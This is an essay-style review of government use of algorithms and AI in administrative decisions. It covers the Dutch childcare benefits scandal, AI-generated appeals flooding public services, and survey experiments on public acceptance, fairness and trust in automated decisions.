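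By then the authority was selecting suspicious applications by computer. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) dates the authority's "risk classification model" to 2013, while the Venice Commission dates the computer system that contained it to 2011. Developers built the model by comparing correct and incorrect past applications. It scored each new application by adding up points for several dozen risk factors, weighted by importance, so applications that resembled earlier incorrect ones scored higher. It also included a self-learning algorithm, which could change how it worked without a programmer writing the change. The system approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official.

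One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it received higher scores. The government told Amnesty International that this did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. The Dutch data protection authority had already concluded in 2020 that the processing was discriminatory.

A high score immediately stopped a family's payments. An official then examined each selected family's application, but she saw the score without the reasons for it, so she could not check whether those reasons were sound. This fits well with Schmitz and Bryson's claim about design, since a system that adds up points for separate factors could probably have listed the ones that raised the score.

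People caused much of the damage without using the model. The authority had to recover enough money to pay for its new fraud detection methods, which gave it a reason to demand repayment whether or not parents had done anything wrong. If an official had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, the authority automatically added a finding of deliberate intent or gross negligence. Parents with that finding lost the right to repay in instalments.

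Officials also targeted whole groups. An anti-fraud team assumed that 80% of the people it looked at were "bad". It stopped the benefits of families who used one childminding agency, but eventually found no fraud there. After an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Amnesty International describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal.

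Parents who wanted to contest a decision could reach the authority only through a call centre, whose staff had apparently been under instructions since 2013 not to help them. The authority refused to tell parents which document was missing or wrong, and it took far too long to handle formal objections. Some parents went to court and won, but the authority appealed to the Council of State, which upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the statute. Dutch administrative law forbids decisions whose harm is out of proportion to their purpose, but the court held that this rule did not apply to reclaimed childcare benefits. It reversed its position only in October 2019. The Venice Commission thinks the statute had allowed a milder reading all along.

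The tax authority also had the varied officials Zacka describes, but conscientious staff made little difference while their superiors did not want to hear from them. Case managers warned about the policy's effects, but senior managers either did not receive the warnings or ignored them. In 2017 the authority's chief legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, set out serious problems in a memo. Officials left it out of the file where it belonged, and parliament did not see the full text until December 2020.

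Between 2012 and 2019, the authority found 25,000 to 35,000 people guilty of malice or gross negligence. In 94% of cases the finding was unjustified, because there was no clear evidence for it, officials had not properly recorded the reason, or they had not told the parents the grounds. Some families lost their homes, and many parents fell ill or separated. After a parliamentary inquiry described an "unprecedented injustice", Prime Minister Mark Rutte apologised on 15 January 2021 and his government resigned, though he went on to lead the next government.

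Repairing the damage has taken longer than causing it. The government promised wronged parents at least €30,000 each, and by mid-2021 about 42,000 had come forward. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), citing an investigation by the newspaper NRC, reports that the finance ministry wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Officials and politicians had again ignored internal warnings about these errors, which delayed help for people the state had harmed.

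Palmen is now the state secretary responsible for compensation. According to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026), the foundation that handles most claims for additional damages was completing about 300 a month in September 2026. It needed to complete at least 675 a month for the government to meet its target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. The government had also promised to re-examine the files of all children the authorities had removed from affected families, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that this is not happening for now. In November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Three members of parliament, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, have questioned the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de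 Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021), a press release, says that the failings were "serious and systemic" but that the rule of law eventually worked. This is accurate but incomplete. Lawyers, journalists, the ombudsman and a few members of parliament forced the facts out, and a government fell. But a correction in 2019 came too late to save the home or marriage of a parent who had faced an unpayable debt since 2013.

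### Whom the public blames

Politicians may be unable to shift voters' blame onto a computer. For *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) ran a survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Participants held a public body just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by its staff.

Respondents held the agency more responsible when it had developed the algorithm in-house than when an outside company had. An agency could therefore escape some blame by buying its system, even though it still chose the supplier and decided how to use the product. Governments that rent language models from a few large companies are in the same position. The survey measured whom people blame in principle, and its Dutch respondents were unusually familiar with the subject. In practice, people would first have to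 learn that discrimination had occurred before they could blame anyone, and that took years in the childcare affair.

### Claims and appeals written by AI

Claimants can also use AI to explain a refusal, find the relevant rule and write a competent appeal in minutes. This could help many of the 8,100 people who would otherwise have stayed silent, but it also gives officials more appeals to read. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses the term "agentic flooding" for AI-enabled surges in the number or complexity of requests that strain a public service.

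A search of 12 countries found 84 possible cases, in 11 jurisdictions, of AI changing the requests people submit. In each case, officials or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI, and in 58 of them officials had done so. In most cases, people used language models to write legally sophisticated text and submitted it themselves. Requests became more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%.

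Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. There is no evidence that claimants have become more likely to win. In Brazil, people have used AI to forge medical certificates for disability benefits. Schmitz and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused any of the surges they discuss, some of which began before ChatGPT appeared, and they judge the strain so far to be moderate.

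At the benefits agency, a surge in appeals would leave less time for other reviews. Suppose the agency normally receives 3,000 appeals a year, including the 900 justified ones. If its twenty reviewers spend two hours on each appeal, they have 19.5 minutes left for each draft. If chatbots triple the number of appeals, that falls to 10.5 minutes. But if wrongly refused people also appeal three times as often, the agency would find 2,700 errors instead of 900, and so identify 1,800 more people whom it owes money.

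Governments can respond quickly by making requests harder to submit. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation. Fees and compulsory appointments reduce demand, but they deter poor and vulnerable people most. Better forms and digital identity checks would avoid much of that harm, although large changes to government systems can take years.

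In a quarter of the cases, governments responded by introducing their own AI tools, mostly for a single step such as detecting forged certificates. An agency under pressure could go further and let AI decide the appeals. The man would then be using a chatbot to appeal a refusal issued by software, and other software would decide the appeal. That decision might be correct, but the law had promised him a person who could overrule the first one.

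### Spending the savings on human contact

In *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2023) opposes a legal right to a human decision because it would bring back human errors that well-tested AI could avoid. But he fears that an automated state would lack feeling, so he proposes that courts consider a right to "human empathy" instead, and that agencies spend some of the time they save on talking to people. According to one study he cites, US federal employees spend only 2% of their working time communicating with anyone outside their agencies.

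American law gives agencies little reason to offer people a hearing when AI makes the decisions. Since *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970, some welfare recipients have had a right to an oral hearing before the state ends their benefits. But the test courts now use to decide what procedures the government must provide weighs only the person's interests, the risk of error and the cost to the government. It gives no weight to being heard for its own sake, so a cheap and accurate AI system would pass easily.

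Ranchordas is more sceptical of attempts to make administration more humane, which many Dutch scholars called for after the childcare affair. She warns that tailoring decisions to individuals and granting many exceptions would conflict with consistency and the rule of law. Coglianese's proposal largely avoids that objection, because the official who listens doesn't have to bend any rule. The danger is that she can only listen. Since people judge authorities partly by how respectfully they are treated, a kind conversation might persuade the refused man to accept a wrong decision.

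The listener should therefore have the power to send a case back for review. If clerks used to spend ten minutes on each of the 900,000 small claims, automating them saves 150,000 hours a year, the work of about 94 people. If the finance ministry let the agency keep a fifth of those hours, staff could hold 60,000 half-hour conversations with people whose claims the AI had refused. Chosen at random from the 90,000 refusals, these people would include about 6,000 of the 9,000 who should have been paid. Staff wouldn't spot every mistake, but even if they missed five out of six, they would find 1,000, compared with the 900 that appeals uncover.

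## What experiments show about public acceptance of AI decisions

An agency that pays staff to talk to refused claimants assumes that people care whether they deal with a person. Researchers have tested this and similar assumptions by asking thousands of people to judge decisions made by officials and by machines. These studies measure perceived legitimacy, perceived fairness and acceptance, so even a clear result cannot establish that an agency has the right to decide.

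The results of ordinary opinion surveys on this subject depend heavily on the question. In *Why do citizens support algorithmic government?*, Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues (2024) gave 17,000 people in 16 OECD countries eight reasons for governments to use algorithms, such as making better use of public money. A narrow majority (55.6%) accepted most of the reasons, ranging from 44.3% in France to 67.2% in Italy. But in a 2019 European survey by Grzymek and Puntschuh, which they cite, 64% chose a statement that they would feel uneasy if computers made decisions about them, and only 16% preferred to have algorithms judge them. People can hold both views, since the first survey was about the advantages of algorithms and the second was about being judged by one.

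In a vignette experiment, researchers write a short scenario and randomly vary its details. Half the participants might read that an official refused a claim, and the other half that a computer did. Because participants are assigned to versions at random, a difference in average ratings too large to be luck must come from the change. Participants who see only one version also find it harder to tell which answer would look respectable.

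A conjoint experiment varies many features at once. Typically, participants see two systems described in a table and pick the one they prefer. One benefits system might be right 99% of the time, allow appeals and leave every decision to AI, while the other is right 80% of the time, allows no appeals and has officials make the final decision. After thousands of such choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature affects what people pick. If participants pick systems with appeals 55% of the time and systems without them 45% of the time, allowing appeals raises a system's chance of being picked by 10 percentage points, averaged over the other features. Participants have to weigh one good thing against another, which they don't have to do when a pollster asks whether they approve of human oversight.

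### Reasons, notice and a person in charge

*Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports one of the most recent experiments, on child protection in Finland. It compares the answers of 842 senior public administrators with those of a representative sample of 3,245 citizens. The researchers varied how transparent the algorithm was and how much discretion people kept over the decision. Transparency and human discretion both raised perceived legitimacy, and the effects were larger among the administrators.

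That difference matters because senior administrators help decide how much discretion to leave to staff. If they assume the public shares their views, they will overestimate how much approval they gain by keeping people in charge. They may still be right to keep people in charge, since they probably know more than most citizens about what a social worker notices on a home visit.

Haim and Yogev (2025), in *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, showed each of 1,213 American adults five proposals for using an algorithm in a government programme. The proposals varied at random in nine features, and participants judged how acceptable, fair and efficient each one was. They were more willing to accept algorithms that came with explanations, notice, the option of a hearing and human involvement in the decision, which are roughly what the law has long required of officials. The type of programme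 mattered most for whether people found an algorithm acceptable and fair, while accuracy mattered most for whether they thought it efficient.

*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) reports an experiment with 4,250 people who matched the German population in age, gender and education. Participants read official letters turning down a refugee who wanted a transfer, a mother who wanted a daycare place and a student who wanted to join a master's programme. Some letters were signed by an official, while the others had no signature and stated that the decision was fully automated. The letters gave either no reasons, a bare statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations, a general rule, or a general rule with an explanation of the individual case.

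When no reasons were given, participants rated automated refusals 0.58 points less fair than human ones on a seven-point scale. Explaining the individual case raised ratings for both, but more for automated refusals, so the gap shrank to about 0.2 points. An automated refusal with an individual explanation scored about 0.6 points higher than an unexplained refusal signed by an official.

Henning and Langenbach also compared two ways of explaining a refusal, by giving its cause or by describing what would have led to a different result. Overall, the choice of explanation made no significant difference. In the daycare case, however, participants thought it fairer to tell the mother that her chosen centres had no free places than to tell her she might have got a place farther from home. Perhaps the second explanation sounded as if it blamed her.

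Even the sentence about applicable regulations raised the ratings, by 0.3 points for automated refusals and 0.4 for human ones. It gave the applicant no information, since officials always have to follow the regulations. An agency could therefore gain some acceptance by adding a stock sentence, a low-effort version of what Abiri calls "legitimacy-washing". Participants also could not check whether a stated reason was the real one, so software that produced convincing but false explanations would presumably have been rated just as highly.

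### How much a human decision-maker adds

Several earlier experiments directly compared people, AI and combinations of the two. In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, Starke and Lünich (2020) gave each of 572 members of a German volunteer panel one of three descriptions of how the EU sets its annual budget. In the first, politicians negotiate it, as they do now. In the second, an AI system calculates the best distribution within a few hours, auditors check it, and two senior members of the European Commission sign it. In the third, the AI system proposes a budget that politicians debate and can change. Everyone saw the same chart of how the EU divides the money.

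Participants rated input legitimacy, here meaning whether citizens could take part and have influence, at 1.90 out of 5 when politicians made the budget, 1.66 when politicians and AI made it together, and 1.45 when AI made it alone. Acceptance of the budget itself scored 3.15, 3.12 and 2.67. All participants saw the same chart, so the scores differed because of how the EU had arrived at the budget. Letting AI draft the budget with politicians still involved lowered input legitimacy somewhat but hardly affected acceptance.

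*Governing algorithmic decisions* (Waldman and Martin, 2022) covered decisions of very different importance: which potholes to fix, which schools get money, where police patrol, what health services a patient receives and which prisoners get parole. One group of 305 Americans rated decisions by people, and another group of 294 rated decisions by a computer program. Each participant read 30 vignettes and used a slider from −100 to 100 to show how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate. In the computer vignettes, the organisation notified citizens that it was using a program, hired a professional to oversee the decision, or did neither.

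In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) asked 1,598 Americans about predicting crime, admitting students to schools and matching refugees with towns. Some participants read that an official decided alone, and others that an algorithm decided and nobody could override it. The rest read that an official made the final decision with an algorithm's help, and that she did her own analysis either always or only sometimes.

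The table shows how participants rated the fairness or legitimacy of each arrangement. For Starke and Lünich, it gives throughput legitimacy, which they measured by asking whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate.

| Experiment | Scale | People alone | People and AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starke and Lünich | 1 to 5 | 2.92 | 2.84 | 2.55 |
| Waldman and Martin | −100 to 100 | −8.72 | 8.94 | −3.86 with notice, −26.39 without |
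| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach | 1 to 7 | 4.89 | 5.20 if the official always makes her own analysis, 4.84 if only sometimes | 4.64 |

AI alone did worse than a combination of people and AI in all three experiments, but the gaps were mostly modest. The gap between people alone and AI alone was about 9% of the scale in Starke and Lünich's experiment and 4% in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's. In the latter, even an algorithm that nobody could override scored above the midpoint. Starke and Lünich conclude that people tend to see AI as illegitimate when it is the only decision-maker. But the existing EU process also scored below the midpoint for input and throughput legitimacy, so it might be more accurate to say that AI alone reduced scores that were already low.

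In Waldman and Martin's study, participants' ratings depended more on the arrangements around a decision, such as oversight, than on who made it. Across all the vignettes, the computer program averaged about −7 and the human decision-makers about −9. Mentioning an overseer raised the rating of an AI decision by 35 points compared with one that had neither notice nor oversight. But participants did not learn whether the overseer could change a decision or ever read a file. The human decision-makers had no overseer, so these figures don't show that people prefer supervised AI to supervised officials.

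The least expected result was that people were more forgiving of mistakes by algorithms than by humans. Each vignette gave an error rate between 10% and 50%, and every additional 10 percentage points lowered the rating of human decisions by 14.84 and that of algorithmic decisions by 10.80. This seems to conflict with research on algorithm aversion, which *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) defines as preferring human forecasters or decision-makers even though algorithms generally do better. Sidhu and colleagues tentatively conclude from earlier research that people may start out trusting an algorithm as much as a person, but take its advice far less seriously once they have seen it make a mistake. Waldman and Martin's participants read an error rate but saw no mistakes happen. People might therefore be more tolerant of a benefits agency that publishes its error rate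 than of one whose errors they see on the news, along with the claimants affected.

### Accuracy and appeals against human involvement

*Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports a conjoint experiment on how much people would give up for human involvement. In December 2019, 2,143 people in the UK chose between pairs of systems for issuing work visas and residents' parking permits. All the systems used AI, but the algorithm's share of the decision ranged from 25% to 100%. Some participants considered parking permits that depended on location, which left officials little discretion, while others considered permits that depended on need and caring responsibilities, which left them a lot.

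The table shows how many percentage points each improvement added to the chance that participants would choose a system.

| Improvement | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is right 99% of the time instead of 80% | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| Applicants can appeal | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Information about the algorithm is available | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Officials make 75% of the decision instead of none | 4 | 3 | 1 |

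Human involvement mattered far less to participants than accuracy or appeals, and the two parking figures for it are too uncertain to rely on. It also did little to make up for other faults, such as low accuracy or no appeals. Horvath and colleagues report that where officials had a lot of discretion over parking, participants preferred to limit the human share to 25%. That result is only weakly significant and might not hold if the experiment were repeated. It is also hard to know what people imagined when they read that an algorithm made 25% of a decision.

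These results can be reconciled with Haim and Yogev's, in which process mattered a great deal, because an appeal is also part of the process and often involves a person. The British participants may have cared less about having a human make the first decision than about being able to reach a human if that decision was wrong. If so, the benefits agency could make its automatic decisions more acceptable by advertising its appeals, although most wrongly refused claimants would never use them.

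Better accuracy would probably not remove every objection to decisions made by AI alone. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants expected an official who used an algorithm and always made her own analysis to be more accurate than an official alone, which partly explains why they rated that arrangement fairest. But they still disliked the algorithm that nobody could override, even after the researchers controlled for their views on accuracy. Some of that dislike must have another source, perhaps that nobody could make an exception.

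### People who choose the algorithm

When participants have money at stake, a majority may prefer an algorithm to a human decision-maker. In *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), participants earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting exercise and a puzzle, so that their earnings reflected luck, effort and talent. The researchers then paired them and asked each person whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's earnings. The human was an anonymous third party with nothing to gain, and the algorithm followed the pattern of decisions that people had made in an earlier study.

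Over 60% of participants chose the algorithm over the human. Chugunova and Luhan had expected people to choose it because they wanted to avoid a biased human, so they told some participants that the human would know which painting each of them had chosen, which could lead the human to favour someone with similar taste. This made no difference to the overall preference. People who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were less likely to choose the algorithm, perhaps because they hoped a human would recognise what they had done to deserve the money.

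Participants were nevertheless slightly more satisfied with decisions made by a human, whatever the decision was. Their view of a decision depended mainly on how much money they received and on their own idea of fairness. They tolerated results that followed a different principle from theirs, such as equal shares when they believed in rewarding effort, but reacted very badly to results that followed no recognisable principle. The public could therefore vote for a benefits agency to use AI and still complain more about its refusals afterwards. This risk seems greatest with a machine-learning model whose decisions nobody can connect to a principle.

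Other researchers have found people almost evenly divided. In an American survey experiment described in Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*, participants chose an algorithm 52.2% of the time, and cost, speed and accuracy strongly influenced their choice. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), the full study, also reports that people tended to stay with whichever kind of decision-maker the researchers first assigned them. Some of the apparent preference for humans may therefore be a preference for the status quo, which could shift toward AI once people are used to it.

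### What separates the results

Stakes explain some of the disagreement. When a computer program made the decision in Waldman and Martin's study, the average rating fell from 1.88 for potholes to −13.49 for parole. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) cites a similar result from Arnesen and colleagues, whose participants viewed AI more favourably for welfare-to-work programmes and refugee settlement than for parole. But Araujo and colleagues, whose work Hermstrüwer and Langenbach discuss, found that people thought algorithms fairer than humans when the consequences were severe. When the stakes are high, people have reason both to want a human who can show mercy and to fear one who is prejudiced or careless.

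Oversight seems to matter more as the stakes rise. Compared with only notifying citizens, hiring an overseer raised the legitimacy of parole decisions by 19 points but that of pothole repairs by only about 2, which could be due to chance. With an overseer, the type of decision no longer had a significant effect on legitimacy. Waldman and Martin had predicted that oversight would help less with important decisions. If their result holds for benefits, an agency with twenty reviewers would gain more approval by assigning them to refusals that could leave someone homeless than by spreading them over every claim.

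Discretion also matters, though its effect is less clear. Public employees in Nagtegaal's study thought human decisions fairer for complex tasks that are hard to quantify, and algorithmic decisions fairer for simple ones. This suggests that AI would seem fairer for checking an income limit, and an official for deciding whether two people live as a couple. Horvath and colleagues' parking result is weak evidence for the opposite. Discretion lets an official understand an unusual household, but it also lets her do favours, so people who expect favouritism may prefer a rigid system.

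Public acceptance of AI decisions depends heavily on which human alternative the researchers offer. Miller and Keiser showed some participants a picture suggesting that Black citizens were underrepresented in the local police. According to Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, Black participants who saw it preferred red-light cameras to a police officer. By contrast, the officials in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's own vignettes made an "in-depth analysis" of each case. Few people would turn down such an official, but a real agency may only be able to offer a caseworker with two minutes per file, or a decision after eight months. Comparing AI with an ideal official exaggerates what the public would lose through automation.

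People also make assumptions about details that researchers leave out. *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers (Extended Abstract)* reports a general preference for human decision-makers even when both performed equally well on paper. The preference came from a group of participants who expected humans to do better in the real world, while another group expected algorithms to do better. Both groups wanted similar performance from humans and algorithms. If this is typical, many objections to AI are predictions about how it will perform, and evidence could change them. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's finding that perceived accuracy does not explain the dislike of AI deciding alone suggests that other objections are not predictions about performance.

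Acceptance also depends on whether people like the outcome, but the experiments handle outcomes so differently that their results are hard to combine. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants never learned the outcome of a case. Henning and Langenbach's participants read only about refusals, and those with children rated the refusal of a daycare place as less fair than others did. In Chugunova and Luhan's experiment, participants won or lost real money, and which of these happened strongly affected how they judged the decision. An experiment that leaves out the outcome probably makes the process look more important than it would seem to someone who has just lost her income.

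Distrust of government can raise or lower support for AI decisions. Someone who distrusts individual officials may welcome software that limits them, but someone who distrusts the government as a whole has little reason to trust the software it buys. Sidhu and colleagues found that people with populist attitudes were less supportive of using algorithms to make government fairer. Right-wing respondents tended to support algorithms for efficiency, and left-wing respondents for fairness. In a Portuguese survey by Martinho, which *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarises, transparency and strong regulation mattered most for building trust in AI in public administration. People might therefore approve of a system in a state whose regulators they respect and oppose the same system in one where they expect nobody to enforce the rules.

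### Newer AI systems

Most of these experiments reveal little about attitudes to modern AI, because participants read only about an "algorithm", a "computer program" or an automated decision. Horvath and colleagues described AI as a set of rules for processing data automatically, which fits 1990s software better than a language model. People who now use chatbots every day may read the same words with different expectations. They may be more impressed by what AI can do, but they have probably also seen a chatbot confidently give a wrong answer.

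The experiment in *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, April 2026) did use a current system. It combined an AI interviewer, which asks people about their experiences of a policy issue, with an interactive display that shows those experiences alongside predictions of who would support the policy. All 181 participants encountered decisions that went against their own preferences. Those who explored the display saw the decisions as more legitimate, had more trust and understood other people's views better.

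This is direct evidence about losers' consent, which the benefits agency needs from the man it refused. But the sample was small, the decisions were collective policy choices, and the AI collected people's experiences without applying a rule to anyone. The man might find the couple rule easier to accept if he heard from people who support it, but that would not help him if the agency had wrongly classed him as part of a couple.

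Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, cover far more people but are less specific to government. *From Tools to Agents* combines 287 effect sizes from over 119,000 people on the acceptance of AI in general. *A Meta-Analysis and Review About the (Un)Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, by Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, pools 67 effects from 21 studies with 7,818 participants, all in business and management. Someone who dislikes an employer's algorithm can sometimes look for another job, but a benefits claimant cannot take a claim to another state. An average across businesses would therefore poorly predict how people will react to an automated benefits agency.

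### From one decision to a whole administration

Participants who judge a single AI decision can assume that the rest of the state works as they know it, for example that someone at the town hall will answer the telephone if the parking system makes a mistake. That assumption would be false in a state where AI makes most decisions, and people might then object to decisions they would have accepted one at a time. But they might object less if they tend to stick with whatever arrangement is in place. An experiment that describes one decision cannot show which effect is stronger.

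Errors would also look different at that scale. A 10% error rate in a vignette suggests scattered mistakes, but a faulty system repeats the same mistake, and the people it wrongs may find one another and hire a lawyer. Waldman and Martin found a smaller penalty for algorithmic mistakes, but their participants were rating error rates stated as percentages, so the finding is weak evidence that the public would forgive another failure like Robodebt.

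A representative survey counts each person once, but the state makes more decisions about some people than others. Sidhu and colleagues found less support for algorithmic government among people on low incomes, who are also more likely to depend on means-tested benefits. Suppose 80% of a country's people receive one AI decision a year and 65% of them accept such decisions, while the other 20% receive ten a year and only 40% of them do. A survey would show that 60% of the public accepts AI decisions, but only 47% of the decisions would concern people who accept them. An assessor should therefore ask for separate results for claimants, taxpayers and permit applicants.

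The surveys also record only what people say about a description. Horvath and colleagues point out that their participants had complete information in a table, whereas people dealing with a real agency may never see such information or look for it. A rating of −20 on a slider does not show whether a participant would refuse to repay a debt or vote against a minister. Small differences in ratings could disappear in practice, or could grow into open resistance after a scandal. To find out, researchers would need to follow real claimants as their claims are refused.

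Henning and Langenbach's result about reasons should carry over best to a heavily automated state, because software can easily produce an individual explanation for every refusal. People also approve of human involvement, but that approval is harder to keep as automation spreads because it depends on having enough officials to be involved. A government could preserve the appearance of human involvement by naming an overseer for each system, and these experiments suggest that the public might reward it.

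Researchers could test the effect of scale more directly by keeping the decision the same and varying how many of the state's other decisions AI makes. All participants would read the same refusal letter, from the same system with the same error rate. Some would read that officials make 90% of the country's other administrative decisions, and the rest that AI makes 90% of them. If both groups rated the refusal alike, an assessor could use the existing single-decision experiments with more confidence. If the second group rated it much lower, the results of those experiments would overstate how much automation the public would accept.

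## Whether acceptance of AI decisions extends to trust in the state

A person whose claim is refused may accept the decision but think less of the government for leaving it to a machine, or resent the decision without trusting the government any less. Most researchers ask only about the decision or the system, so their experiments can't distinguish these cases. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) described whole public services to people and then asked them about the state.

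Government use of AI can be treated as a problem of delegation. Principal-agent theory studies what can go wrong when someone hands a task to another party whose work they cannot fully watch. If that party is an AI system, officials may not be able to tell how it decides, people may have no effective way to challenge it, and the state may lose the staff it would need to take the work back.

The study covers 1,198 members of a British online panel, who resembled the population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each read three scenarios, about tax returns, welfare claims and bail, in one of five randomly chosen versions. One version described officials doing the work, and another described AI doing it faster and more consistently. The other three each added to the favourable description of AI a paragraph about dependency, a lack of effective appeals, or secrecy. The dependency paragraph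 for welfare described an agency that had laid off many officials, where nobody left could find out why the AI kept making errors with self-employed applicants.

After each scenario, participants rated four statements from 1 to 7. Two measured trust in the government to "always act in the best interests of its citizens" and to make quick and good decisions. The other two measured a sense of lost control: "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" and "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control". Participants also said whether the state should use more AI, less, or about the same amount.

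| Version of the scenario | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI does it, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, with a paragraph on dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, with a paragraph on weak appeals | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, with a paragraph on secrecy | 2.66 | 5.43 |

The favourable description of AI raised trust in government by half a point, but it also made people feel less in control. The paragraph on dependency lowered trust below its level among those who read about officials, and raised the share of people scoring above the midpoint for lost control from 45.4% to 81.6%. Among those who read about officials, 45.4% also wanted the state to use more AI. Only 23% did after reading the favourable description, perhaps because the scenario already included as much AI as they wanted. After the paragraphs about risks, between 65.6%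 and 70.5% wanted less.

The welfare results, which matter most for a benefits agency, differed somewhat from those for tax and bail. The favourable description raised trust by 0.67 points, more than in the other two cases, and increased the sense of lost control by an amount small enough to be chance. The paragraphs on dependency and weak appeals lowered trust by only 0.24 and 0.20 points compared with officials, which could also be chance, though both still greatly increased the sense of lost control. A likely reason is that the officials in this scenario took four to six weeks over a standard claim, while the AI often approved simple ones within a day, and people may tolerate a welfare office's other faults if it pays on time.

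### Failure by success

Wuttke and colleagues fear a process they call "failure by success". A government introduces AI for routine work, services improve and trust rises, so the government extends AI to more of its work. People then begin to notice that officials can no longer check the systems or do without them, and trust falls.

One result from their pre-test, with 301 other people, supports this. Participants who had read only about AI's benefits agreed more strongly that the government could no longer function effectively without AI, by 0.81 points, than those who had read about officials. The text about benefits had not mentioned dependency, so some people apparently inferred it themselves. A government might therefore not be able to advertise its success with AI without drawing attention to the risk of dependency.

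The main experiment is weaker evidence because the version about officials mentioned delays, mistakes and inconsistency but had no paragraph of risks to match the one about AI. Human administration can also lose its experts, hide its reasons and make appeals useless, as the Dutch tax authority did to parents. Wuttke and colleagues would have needed an equally bleak paragraph about officials to show that these faults do more damage when AI is involved. The favourable version also changed both who did the work and how well they did it, so faster officials might have raised trust just as much.

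The wording probably enlarged the effects too. In the tax scenario, participants read in the paragraph on weak appeals that "an anonymous machine" made the most important decisions, and then rated a statement about "anonymous forces". The paragraphs on dependency described a state that had lost control of its system, so anyone who believed them should have reported a loss of control. It is also unclear which state participants had in mind. In the scenarios, they were asked to imagine how their country worked, and the statements that followed began "In this country". They could therefore have distrusted the imagined government without thinking any worse of the real one.

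Wuttke and colleagues showed that a description of one service can change what people say about the whole government right after they read it. None of the participants had lived under such a system, and the researchers acknowledge that the scenarios were hypothetical and that they could not survey people in the future. The sequence they hypothesize, satisfaction followed by disillusionment, remains untested. Testing it would require following the same people for years in places that automate at different times.

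### Workers with an algorithm for a boss

A field experiment gave American workers some experience of decisions made by an algorithm. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* reports the experiment's broader conclusion that people are open to learning about AI and revising their views.

In February 2023, Yotam Margalit and other researchers began recruiting people who did small paid jobs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform. More than 1,500 completed the study, which included three surveys. The first asked whether they supported using predictive algorithms instead of people for government decisions such as granting parole or allocating food stamps. A few days later, either an algorithm or a named member of staff assigned each worker a job. Some got the more attractive job, which paid $3, while others were told they were less suited to it and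 would earn $1. Everyone actually did the same work, rating comments by experts. Several days later, what looked like a different employer asked for their views on government algorithms again.

There was no evidence that having an algorithm as a boss changed workers' support for AI in public policy, whether the algorithm had given them good news or bad. But workers with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into it.

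The comments the workers read had more influence on their opinions. Some workers rated comments mostly about AI's benefits, some mostly about its risks, and others about fashion. Compared with the fashion group, those who read about benefits were 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, and those who read about risks were 8 points less likely. Opinions on using AI for parole and restraining orders hardly changed.

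These results suggest that "failure by success" would require publicity. People may use an automated service for years without drawing political conclusions, then change their minds when a journalist or auditor describes how it works. This fits Wuttke and colleagues' finding that a single paragraph can greatly change people's answers.

However, the experiment gave participants only a mild experience of algorithmic decisions. The job took minutes, the difference in pay was $2, and the boss was a private employer. Someone who cannot pay the rent because a state system refused her claim has much more reason to connect the experience with politics. About a quarter of the workers assigned by the algorithm did not later identify it as the decision-maker, though allowing for this did not change the result. Only 15% of participants were familiar with ChatGPT. The experiment also measured support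 for government algorithms, not trust in government.

### Confidence in the state and in its AI

Large surveys cover more people and countries, but they cannot show causation. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports a 2025 survey that asked people how confident they were in government agencies' use of AI. On average across the countries, 43% were confident that services would be better tailored to people's needs and 42% that costs would fall. Fewer were confident of fair treatment (35%), openness about where government used AI (34%) or protection of personal information (32%). Some 37% were confident that people would keep the final say in critical areas, while 36% were not.

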